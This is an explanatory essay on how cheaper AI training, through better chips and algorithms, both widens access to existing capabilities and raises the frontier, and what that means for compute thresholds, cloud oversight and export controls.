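# How cheaper AI training affects compute controls: wider access and a higher frontier

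## Falling training costs and what compute controls are for

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the process that sets them. A computer works through the training data, measures how far the model's output is from the right one, adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this many times. Researchers call this work, and also the chips that do it, compute. They measure the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The largest training runs have now likely passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

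Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI work. Running the same model takes a cluster of only a few. Across the whole industry, however, inference uses more compute than training, because a popular model serves millions of people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI compute already went to inference.

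Developers spend so much on training compute because more of it has reliably produced better models. For a given design, a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow, a regularity known as a scaling law. That error measures performance in a narrow sense. People care about capability, meaning what the model can do in the world, such as fix a program or explain a chemical synthesis. Better performance generally brings more capability, but nobody can predict capability from performance with much confidence, and a particular skill may appear suddenly.

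### From dollars to performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses two functions to model how investment in training produces AI performance with a particular algorithm and dataset. An investment of i dollars yields a compute budget b = f_h(i), where f_h is hardware price performance, the number of operations a dollar buys. That budget yields performance p = f_a(b), where f_a is algorithmic efficiency, the performance a given number of operations produces. Combining them gives p = f_a(f_h(i)), and the paper calls the combined function compute efficiency. The model assumes that the developer has enough data and leaves out the engineering skill that a large training run requires.

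Both links improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less to reach each year (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

AI hardware improves steadily but not especially fast. Between 2006 and 2021, the operations per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, which is growth of 1.4-fold a year. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reports that costs fell 30% a year, which is the same rate. Algorithms have improved faster. In image recognition, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

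The rates of hardware and algorithmic improvement multiply. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold (near the low end of current estimates), compute efficiency rises about 4.2-fold a year. A training run that costs $100 million today would then cost about $24 million in a year and under $6 million in two. Researchers often account for algorithmic progress using effective compute, which is the number of operations performed multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date.

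The standard historical example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Pilz and colleagues report that training a classifier to 93% accuracy on it cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The target is lenient because an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the model's top five guesses, as *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) explains. DAWNBench was a Stanford contest to reach that target cheaply. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the contest's training cost fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, while the operations needed for about the same accuracy fell only 10-fold. So at least an 18-fold saving came from better chips, cheaper cloud rental, and programmers who had learned to use the chips more fully.

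Image classification is now a small job. A more recent figure, for language models, comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

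This is the cost of running models, though, and we can infer little from it directly about the cost of training them. It is also a market price, so it includes profit margins. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a performance level first appears, and suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium before competitors arrive. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove such effects. They estimated that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, and attributed about 3-fold of that to algorithms. Over the same period, the price of running the best models available at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

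### How fast algorithms improve

Barnett cites published estimates of algorithmic progress in training that run from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, an uncomfortably wide range for a number that so much policy depends on.

The low figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 studied 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises their result: the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant or a problem-solver and has produced much of the recent progress.

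The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Barnett also works. For each capability score, the post finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them and draws a line through those models over time. The median slope was 16-fold a year, and an average with subjectively chosen weights gave nearly 60-fold. In the full post, the slopes run from 2-fold at one score to almost 30,000-fold at another, where the line passes through six models released within seven months. A critic suspected that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models known for using a lot of compute. Removing both cut the average to 44-fold and left the median unchanged, so the critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable.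 The post's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Part of the gap arises because people are measuring different things. MIRI's figure is for catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the capability is achievable and can use the leader's model to reach it. They can train a smaller model on its outputs, a technique called distillation, and the usual accounts of training compute count only the compute used to train the smaller model. Catch-up is the right thing to measure when asking who else will soon have a capability, but some of it depends on someone having already trained the stronger model.

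Poor data explains the rest of the gap. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that companies often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks saturate before they can show a long trend, and statistical models assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time. The last assumption is badly wrong. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found differences of up to 61-fold in the compute required for a given capability. Some gains may also grow with the size of the training run, which a single yearly rate cannot capture. The 3-fold estimate has also become less certain, since updated data widened its confidence interval to between 1.5- and 64-fold. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, gives a personal best guess of 10-fold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. The evidence doesn't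 support an estimate much more precise than several-fold a year, possibly far higher.

### What compute controls are

Compute controls are rules that act on chips, data centres or training runs. Governments use them because the other ingredients of AI are so hard to control. Anyone can copy an algorithm once its inventors publish it, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Trained models are also easy to copy. The parameters of the leading open-weight models, which anyone may download, take up around one terabyte, as Barnett notes, and fit on a portable drive.

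Chips are physical objects, and large numbers of them are conspicuous. According to Sastry and colleagues, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The buildings that house such clusters can cost billions of dollars and need permits and grid connections. Outsiders can also estimate a cluster's computing capacity. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*Our latest work*).

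Regulators can count chips and look up how many operations a second each performs. Whoever has a chip can withhold it by refusing to sell it or rent it out, or by unplugging it. A handful of firms dominate the design of advanced chips, their fabrication and the production of the lithography machines used to make them, so regulators have few companies to watch.

None of this works perfectly. Observers can see a data centre without knowing what runs inside it, and they cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone. Smugglers also get chips past export controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, points to trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia.

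The controls come in three main forms. The first is a training threshold, a number of operations above which a developer takes on legal duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and to share the results of safety tests. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations when Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

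Cloud oversight works through the companies that rent chips to most developers. It usually relies on a know-your-customer rule, like those in banking, that requires providers to check who their clients are and report very large jobs. The 2023 order applied such checks to foreign customers and required reports on any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with fast enough internal networking. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a customer can avoid detection by splitting the work among several providers.

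Export controls deny AI hardware to particular countries. In October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI or the advanced equipment for making them. It updated the rules a year later. The rules target data-centre chips and mostly exclude gaming chips.

Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, American and British approaches all relied on developers to report their own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

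### Two different jobs

People often want compute controls to serve two purposes. The first is oversight of the few organisations that train the most capable models, which means knowing what they are building, making them test it, and being able to intervene. The second is denial, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from many other actors, such as smaller companies, criminals and rival states. The EU threshold mainly serves oversight, since it forbids nothing by itself, while export controls serve denial. Barnett describes a stricter regime that would do both by banning training above a set amount of compute and requiring every sizeable cluster of chips to be in a monitored data centre.

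Falling costs directly undermine denial. For Barnett's regime to hold, dangerous models must need large, monitored clusters, and whatever people can train below the threshold must stay harmless. Efficiency gains weaken both conditions. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will fall below a 10^25 threshold in about 25 months. At 10-fold a year it takes one year, and at 60-fold less than seven months. Regulators can lower the threshold, but each cut extends the controls to more people, with smaller machines and more innocent reasons for owning them. At Barnett's end point, someone can train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, and controls on compute could no longer prevent it.

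Oversight of the leaders does not obviously fail in the same way. They remain the biggest spenders even when last year's model becomes cheap to reproduce. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and a buyer on that scale is hard to miss. Pilz and colleagues think that if the worst risks come from the most capable models, overseeing the largest spenders can address those risks "at least for a time". How long depends on whether the leaders stay ahead, and on how much harm less advanced capabilities can do once they are widely available.

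## Two effects of one efficiency gain

The distinction between an access effect and a performance effect began with data rather than compute, when many researchers were looking for ways to train good models on fewer examples. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) found that such methods would let a newcomer with little data build something useful, and would also let a firm with a lot of data build something better than before. Efficiency gains would therefore not simply hurt the large firms whose huge datasets kept competitors out.

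### The original argument

Let f(d) be the performance a system reaches when its developer trains it on a quantity of data d. Tucker and colleagues assume that more data always helps, so f(d′) > f(d) whenever d′ > d. They also assume that returns eventually diminish. Beyond some quantity m, the same extra amount of data Δ does less for a developer who already has more:

f(d′ + Δ) − f(d′) < f(d + Δ) − f(d), for all d′ > d > m.

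An improvement in data efficiency replaces f(d) with f(g(d)), where g(d) > d for every d. Here g(d) is the amount of data a developer would have needed before the improvement to get the same result that d gives now. If g(d) = 3d, for example, 1,000 examples now give the same result as 3,000 did before.

The performance effect is that every developer does better with the data it already has. Since g(d) > d and more data always helps, f(g(d)) > f(d). The access effect is that any given level of performance now takes less data. If g is continuous, some d′ < d is still worth at least d under the new methods, so g(d′) ≥ d and f(g(d′)) ≥ f(d). For example, if g(d) = 3d, a developer needs only 334 examples to match a system trained on 1,000 examples with the old methods.

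Neither proof depends on diminishing returns, which only affect how much performance a developer already far along the curve gains.

Tucker and colleagues used the example of faked video to show why the access effect matters for misuse. One system of the time could imitate a person from as few as 32 video frames. It would have been much less disruptive if it had needed thousands of hours of footage.

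The form of g matters a good deal for competition. g might add a fixed amount, giving f(d + c), as if everyone received the same extra data. This suits transfer learning, where a developer first trains on data from another task. If one firm has a million examples and its rival has 10,000, the ratio between them is 100 to 1. If each gets another million, the ratio drops to about 2 to 1. g might instead multiply the data, giving f(a × d) with a > 1, as when better sensors make every example more informative. If a = 10, the two firms have the equivalent of 10 million and 100,000 examples, and the ratio is still 100 to 1. The general form f(g(d)) also allows the ratio to widen.

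As long as g is increasing, though, the firm with more data stays ahead. Tucker and colleagues conclude that better data efficiency leaves the rank order of developers unchanged if they all have the same algorithms. In a winner-take-all market, better data efficiency would then not change who wins.

### From data to money

Pilz and colleagues, who credit the earlier paper for much of their model, put money where it had data. They circulated their version in 2023 and published it in 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. Performance now depends on an investment of i dollars through the two steps already described, p = f_a(f_h(i)). Writing f_c for the combined function and t for the date, the claim is that

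f_c^(t+1)(i) > f_c^t(i),

so the same money buys more performance at the later date.

On a graph with investment on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, greater compute efficiency moves the whole curve. The curve shifts left because any given level of performance can be reached at a lower cost, which is the access effect. It also shifts up because the same budget now achieves higher performance, which is the performance effect.

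Comparisons with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, illustrate how efficiency gains both lower the cost of a given level of performance and raise the performance possible with a given amount of compute. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute to train, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. As an example of the second effect, Epoch AI points to gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It took about the same training compute as GPT-3 and does substantially better on MMLU, a test made up of exam questions from many subjects.

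These are two ways of reading one movement, and a single statistical fit can give both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F with a straight line:

C = k ln F + b.

The slope k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b rises as algorithms and data improve. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168. A developer who kept training compute fixed would therefore gain about 0.3 units of capability a year, roughly half the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability would fall by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

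The figure for compute savings is much less certain, because its formula has k in an exponent. When Ho and colleagues estimated the slope k from one family of Meta's Llama models at a time, the yearly gain in capability ranged from 0.26 to 0.40 units, while the yearly saving in compute ranged from 4-fold to 20-fold. This sensitivity probably explains some of the wide spread in published estimates of algorithmic progress, nearly all of which report the saving.

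Eth and Davidson use similar terms for a different distinction in work on whether AI could speed up its own development. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explains that they count a change as a capability improvement if a system can take on new tasks or do old ones better, and as an efficiency improvement if it can reach a given capability with less compute. These are two kinds of improvement, whereas the access and performance effects both result from a single better training method.

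### Why a policy usually gets both

A policy that changes how fast training gets cheaper therefore affects both access and the frontier. Suppose a government pays for research into cheaper training so that universities can afford to build better models. If the researchers publish their methods, the largest companies will use them with far larger budgets and advance the frontier too. A government that discouraged such research to keep dangerous capabilities expensive would also slow the leading companies. Export controls, which restrict one actor's compute, limit both the existing capabilities that actor can match and how far it can advance beyond them, but leave both effects in place for everyone else.

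The two effects do not always occur together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that algorithmic advances can bring qualitatively new capabilities. If the old methods could not have produced a capability at any budget, performance rises but there is no earlier cost to reduce. A legal limit on the capability of trained models could also separate the effects. If everyone obeyed it, the leaders would stop improving at the limit, while the cost of reaching it would keep falling and smaller developers would catch up.

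The access effect is easier to measure than the frontier effect, since anyone can pick an old benchmark score and check what it costs to reach now. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists as a limitation of the compute efficiency metric that it shows how cheaply developers can reach a given level of capability, but not the highest level they could reach. A tenfold drop in the cost of reaching some score is therefore indirect evidence about the frontier, but it doesn't show what the leading developers can now do with the savings.

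### A worked example

Suppose that a capability, X, costs $100 million in training compute at the start, and that one developer spends exactly that much. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so compute efficiency rises 3.92-fold. These are older rates, but they will do for an illustration. After t years, a constant budget that first bought C₀ of compute buys effective compute of

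(1.4 × 2.8)^t × C₀ = 3.92^t × C₀.

A developer with a smaller budget of i dollars reaches X when 3.92^t × i equals $100 million. Solving for t gives the wait in years:

t = ln($100 million / i) / ln 3.92.

This comes to about 1.7 years for a developer with a $10 million budget and about 5.1 years for one with $100,000. The table shows how much effective compute each budget buys as the cost of X falls, where 1 is the amount needed for X.

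| Years from start | Cost of X | $100 million budget | $10 million budget | $100,000 budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $100 million | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1.7 | $10 million | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3.4 | $1 million | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 5.1 | $100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |

The cost column shows the access effect, and each budget column shows the performance effect. The leader has 10 times its starting effective compute when the $10 million developer reaches X, and 1,000 times when the $100,000 developer does.

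The wait depends on the logarithm of the budget, so large differences in budgets lead to fairly modest differences in waits. Each tenfold cut in budget adds 1.7 years, and each halving adds about six months.

The split of the gain between hardware and algorithms also matters. Over 5.1 years, hardware contributes a factor of about 5.5 and algorithms a factor of about 180. If X took 10^26 FLOP at the start, the developer with $100,000 can reach it by the end with about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The leader's $100 million then buys about 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator who counted only operations would see the leader's training run grow 5.5-fold, although its effective compute grew 1,000-fold.

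Newer estimates shorten the waits. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. With Anson Ho's best guess of a further 10-fold gain a year from algorithms and data, the $10 million developer could afford X in about 10 months and the $100,000 developer in about 2.6 years. The smaller developer would wait 6.3 years at the low end of Ho's range (2-fold) and 1.6 years at the high end (50-fold). In every case, developers with larger budgets reach X first.

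Progress is also less smooth than a yearly rate suggests. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* shows that the performance a dollar bought rose little each quarter until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. X might therefore stay too expensive for a small developer for a year or more and then become affordable quite suddenly.

### What a constant ratio leaves open

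In the table, the $100 million developer always has 10 times the effective compute of the $10 million developer and 1,000 times that of the $100,000 developer. These ratios stay constant if budgets do, because the same growth factor multiplies every developer's effective compute. This is the multiplying case from the argument about data.

Even if the ratio of effective compute between the $100 million and $10 million developers stays constant, the gap in their capabilities may still change. Whether it does depends on how performance rises with compute and which measure of performance we care about.

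On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so the gap between two developers stays constant if the ratio of their compute does. At their average slope, a developer that always had a tenth of its rival's compute would stay 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units, behind indefinitely. That is close to the gap between the original GPT-4 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

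By contrast, the absolute gap in prediction error between the two developers narrows, falling to about a third of its original size over 5.1 years. In the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues use in their 2025 paper, the part of the error that more training can remove is proportional to C^(−0.155). The smaller developer's removable error is always about 1.4 times the leader's, so the gap shrinks as both errors do.

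The gap can also grow in terms of the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Ho and colleagues found that a model's score on their scale predicts this length, which rises exponentially with the score. A fixed gap of 0.39 units therefore means that the leader's model handles tasks about four times as long. If the smaller developer's model manages one-hour tasks and the leader's manages four-hour tasks, the lead is three hours. When the smaller developer's model reaches 10 hours, the leader's is at about 42, and the lead is about 32 hours.

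These calculations are rough, because the slope comes from just three families of models and the formula for task length may well fail for models much better than those it was fitted to. Still, with the same two developers and the same budgets, the gap shrinks, holds steady or grows depending on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works out in general on which measures the gap closes. A performance effect does not by itself guarantee the leaders a lasting advantage in anything people value.

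### Three simplifying assumptions

Pilz and colleagues make three assumptions to keep the basic model simple, and drop each of them later in their paper.

They assume that every developer's spending on compute stays constant, but the leaders have raised theirs sharply. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, less than a twentieth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The assumption is useful mainly because it isolates the effect of efficiency. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms and data contributed 0.3 of those units, only a little over half.

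They also assume that every developer gets the same efficiency gains at the same time. This assumption fails when a company keeps its best methods secret or gets hardware for less than others pay, as Google and Amazon do with the chips they design.

Finally, they assume that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Many people instead pay for access to someone else's model or download one that its developer has released. A released model is similar to the fixed addition in the argument about data, because everyone who downloads it benefits from the same large training run, and those with the smallest budgets gain the most in proportion.

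Growing budgets and unequal efficiency gains mostly favour the leaders, while released models favour everyone else. We have no reason to expect these effects to cancel out, so the waits in the worked example are best read as showing the effect of budget differences alone.

Another assumption in the model is that more effective compute produces a more capable AI system, but GPT-5 complicates this. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, concentrating on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 still scores well above GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale. A developer's largest training run may not produce its most capable model, even if the developers with the most compute still tend to have the best models.

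### Who discovers a capability first

Pilz and colleagues use the model to trace how a capability spreads among three kinds of actor. Frontier developers spend heavily to advance the state of the art. Secondary developers invest substantially without trying to lead, such as companies that build AI into their own products. Small actors, such as individuals and academic groups, have very little money for compute.

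At first, nobody can train a model with capability X. As training becomes more efficient, frontier developers reach X, and for a while only they have it. With further efficiency gains, secondary developers reach it too, and eventually an individual can afford to train a model with X. By then, both frontier and secondary developers have moved well beyond it.

So the largest spenders should discover new capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which showed abilities in mathematical reasoning and programming not seen in earlier models. If a new capability makes a product possible for the first time, the frontier developers may also have that market to themselves until efficiency improves again.

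This prediction follows almost directly from the assumptions. If more money always buys more performance, and a capability appears once performance passes some level, then the developer with the most money must reach the capability first. The prediction therefore depends on developers being about equally good at turning money into performance. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* suggests that nobody is likely to keep a lead at the frontier without access to rapidly growing amounts of compute, which supports the prediction. But the 61-fold differences it found in compute efficiency are larger than the tenfold gap between a $10 million budget and a $100 million one, so a smaller developer with much better methods could, in principle, reach a capability first.

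The same reasoning applies to dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons. Most of these probably require high performance, so frontier developers are likely to encounter them first. Heim and Pilz add in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that by the time a secondary developer reaches one dangerous capability, a frontier developer may already have a more dangerous one. Governments would then have to deal with the first capability spreading to actors they can't easily watch while a few companies hold the second.

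The critical period, as Heim and Pilz call it, is the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread to many less well-funded groups. Developers and governments can use this time to test what the capability does, warn those at risk and build defences. In the worked example, it lasts 1.7 years if the dangerous actor has $10 million and 5.1 years if it has $100,000. The newer central estimates shorten these to 10 months and 2.6 years. The length depends on the difference in budgets and the speed of efficiency gains, not on how dangerous the capability is.

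Some of that time may be wasted, because the first developer to train a model with a dangerous capability may not notice it right away. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, developers may miss some of what their models can do, and that some dangers may become apparent only after many people have access. The critical period starts when the capability exists, even if no one knows about it. If the developer takes a year to discover the capability, more than half of the warning time in the $10 million case is gone.

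The prediction also fails for dangerous capabilities that never needed much compute. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes. It took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, around a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed in the same year. Similar specialised tools could help someone design a pathogen, and a secondary developer or a university laboratory could build one before any frontier developer did. Such a model could also fall outside rules written with biology in mind, since AlphaFold's training compute was about a thousandth of even the special biological threshold in the 2023 US executive order.

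## Which developers gain most from greater efficiency

In the worked example, every developer had the same efficiency gains and a constant budget. In practice, gains differ between developers and budgets change, and some improvements help large training runs more than small ones.

### Gains that grow with scale

Researchers rate a new training method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs for a given result divided by the compute the new one needs. Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that this gain is the same for every training run, in which case a new method helps all developers in the same proportion. If the gain is larger for larger runs, the method helps the developers with the most compute more than the rest.

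In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such gains in a modern language model. They began with ablations, experiments that reverse one design choice and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same error. Most choices reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the actual improvement over an older type of network was 7.9-fold, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying them together.

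That older network was the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. It was the standard design for language models until researchers at Google introduced the Transformer in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a range of sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each. If E is the part of the prediction error that more training can remove and C is training compute, the curves are:

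Transformer: E = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: E = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

A Transformer's error falls faster than an LSTM's as compute grows. To match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The efficiency gain from switching to a Transformer is therefore proportional to C^0.39, so a run with ten times the compute gets about 2.4 times the gain.

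Suppose the $100 million and $10 million developers both switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The leader still has ten times the compute, but that advantage now makes a bigger difference. The smaller developer's removable error was 17% higher than the leader's with LSTMs, and is 24% higher with Transformers.

The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting mistaken advice about how to use extra compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of it for a bigger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model and its training data should grow together, a rule called Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it. The two rules perform about equally well in the small runs that Kaplan and colleagues studied, but the newer rule does better in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published scaling laws and did not test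 it themselves.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 for a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The first two changes, which are scale-dependent, account for 88% of the gain, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply.

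For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from better algorithms could be as low as 20-fold. Moore's law, the doubling of the transistors on a chip about every two years, would have given a 32-fold gain in a decade. Someone training very small models could therefore have gained less from better algorithms than from better chips.

Improvements like these do more to raise the frontier than to widen access. They cut the cost of high performance by a factor of thousands, but only developers who can afford a fairly large training run benefit.

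### How far to trust the extrapolation

The direction of this result is better supported than its size. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2017. No LSTM run reached 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure comes from extending the fitted curves across five orders of magnitude. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this "heroically extrapolating" and points out that the strength of scale-dependence may change with scale.

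Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the estimated total gain depends on the gap between the two exponents by changing the gap by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of it in every case. LSTMs might scale better if people had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent on Transformers.

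The study covers only pre-training and leaves out anything discovered after 2023. Even its 2023 figure is for a run far below the frontier, since training GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) suggests that scale may matter even more than Gundlach and colleagues found. They count mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, as a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought cites one study that put the gain at 7-fold for a run of 10^22 FLOP and another that put it at 20-fold for 10^20. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute.

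Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning, may also depend on scale. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A small model that hardly ever succeeds gives the training little to strengthen. Forethought thinks this dependence on scale is likely, but knows of no experiment that settles the matter.

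Better data may instead favor small developers. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models on every combination of seven public datasets and seven published model recipes, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. They suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for bad text, while a very large model can absorb almost any slightly useful text. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering helps at low compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If that holds generally, a well-filtered public dataset helps small developers most.

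Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, well below the usual estimate of 3-fold. They give several possible reasons for the difference, including their choice of tests and recipes. Another is that many gains appear only in larger runs.

Scale-dependence also makes it harder to say how quickly today's capabilities will become cheap. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it doesn't grow when compared with ordinary Transformers, because under their assumptions that gain is always twofold. The 63% growth involves no new discoveries. It arises because larger training runs benefit more from the switch to Transformers, which developers have already made.

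To predict when a small developer will be able to reproduce a current frontier model, we need to know the rate of improvement over current methods. Long-run averages that start from the LSTM era may overstate that rate.

### Methods that developers keep secret

A company that keeps an improvement secret gets the performance effect without giving others the access effect. Pilz and colleagues illustrate the change in publication habits with OpenAI, which released details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods still spread through leaks, employees who change companies, and other researchers having the same idea, but this takes time. Large developers can also afford big teams of strong researchers, so they often make the discoveries first.

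In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tried to measure what such methods are worth. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this regression:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

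The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. The slope β came to 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds.

We can also use the slope to convert the other effects into amounts of compute. Models from the last part of the period scored 0.69 higher than models from the first part, after controlling for compute and developer. Getting the same increase from scale alone would take about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)). Mertens and colleagues interpret this increase as the progress that all developers shared.

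Each developer's advantage over small developers, calculated in the same way, ranged from 2.3-fold for DeepSeek to about 60-fold for Microsoft and Nvidia. For OpenAI and Anthropic, whose secrets matter most for the frontier, the coefficients imply advantages of roughly 10-fold and 9-fold, but the margins of error are wide enough to include no advantage. Neither company publishes its training compute, so the regression relies on an outsider's estimates.

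Microsoft's lead may also come partly from the compute of larger models, which the regression doesn't include. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of training on synthetic data, which is often text from a larger model.

Efficiency varied nearly as much within companies as between them. After controlling for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th. Some of these models had special purposes and others were probably experiments. Still, a company with a reliable secret method for training efficiently would presumably use it more consistently.

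### Compute at the frontier and efficiency below it

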